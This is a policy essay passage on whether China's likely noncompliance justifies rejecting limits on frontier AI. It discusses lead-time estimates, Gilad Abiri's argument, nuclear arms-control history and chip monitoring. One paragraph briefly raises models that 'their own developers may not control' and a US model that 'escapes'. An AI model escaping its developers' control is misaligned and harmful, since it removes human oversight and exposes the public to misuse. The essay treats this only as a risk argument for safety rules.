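The most common objection to any limit on frontier AI is that China would not follow it. This objection holds only if the rules would slow American companies meaningfully, China would continue at the same speed, and losing the lead would do more damage than the rules prevent.

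Most of the proposed rules do not meet the first of these conditions, because a company can report an incident or write a risk assessment while its researchers carry on working. Some rules would protect the American lead over China. A developer's head start is worth very little if spies can steal its finished model, so a duty to secure models would slow China more than it slowed the United States.

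A long wait, by contrast, could erase the American lead over China. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is nine months and each new generation of American models is delayed by another 90 days, the lead disappears after three generations. With delays of 45 days it lasts for six generations, and with delays of 14 days for almost 20. These figures assume that delays in America don't slow China at all. But Chinese developers learn from American models, so some of the delay would probably pass to them.

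In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that giving up safety rules would not secure America's lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months while American developers faced almost no binding rules on AI, so a lack of rules didn't preserve the lead. Abiri concludes that it makes no sense to trade permanent safety for an advantage that lasts a few months.

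The reply is a strong argument against the idea that deregulation guarantees a lasting lead, but it doesn't show that a small lead is worthless. If AI soon does most of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it did in the past. A 2% gap between published models is also weak evidence about the gap between models that companies haven't released. And short leads can support the opposite conclusion, because a country that is only slightly ahead could lose its lead after a short delay.

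Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation, and credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. The evidence on car exhausts shows only that a measurable target improved a mature technology. There is no comparable evidence yet for frontier AI.

His argument about security is more persuasive. If each country drops its safeguards because it fears the other, both end up with models that criminals can misuse and that their own developers may not control. A US lead in AI doesn't protect Americans if a US model escapes. Vermeer similarly thinks that international competition might be the greatest source of risk from AI.

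Nuclear history offers some support to both sides. American officials hoped to keep a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. However, the weapons spread less than President Kennedy feared in the 1960s. He thought 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only ten have ever acquired them. Rivals who distrusted each other still agreed on limits, mainly on uranium, plutonium, tests and missiles, which inspectors could monitor. An agreement on AI would also need to cover something inspectors could monitor, and large stocks of specialised chips are the most obvious candidate.

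Amodei would combine limits at home with tighter controls on chip exports and talks with China about safety. The White House has already taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this is a long way from an agreement to slow down. Until there is such an agreement, the China argument is a good reason to keep any compulsory wait short or to make it depend on what China does, but a poor reason to reject requirements for reporting, security or outside tests.
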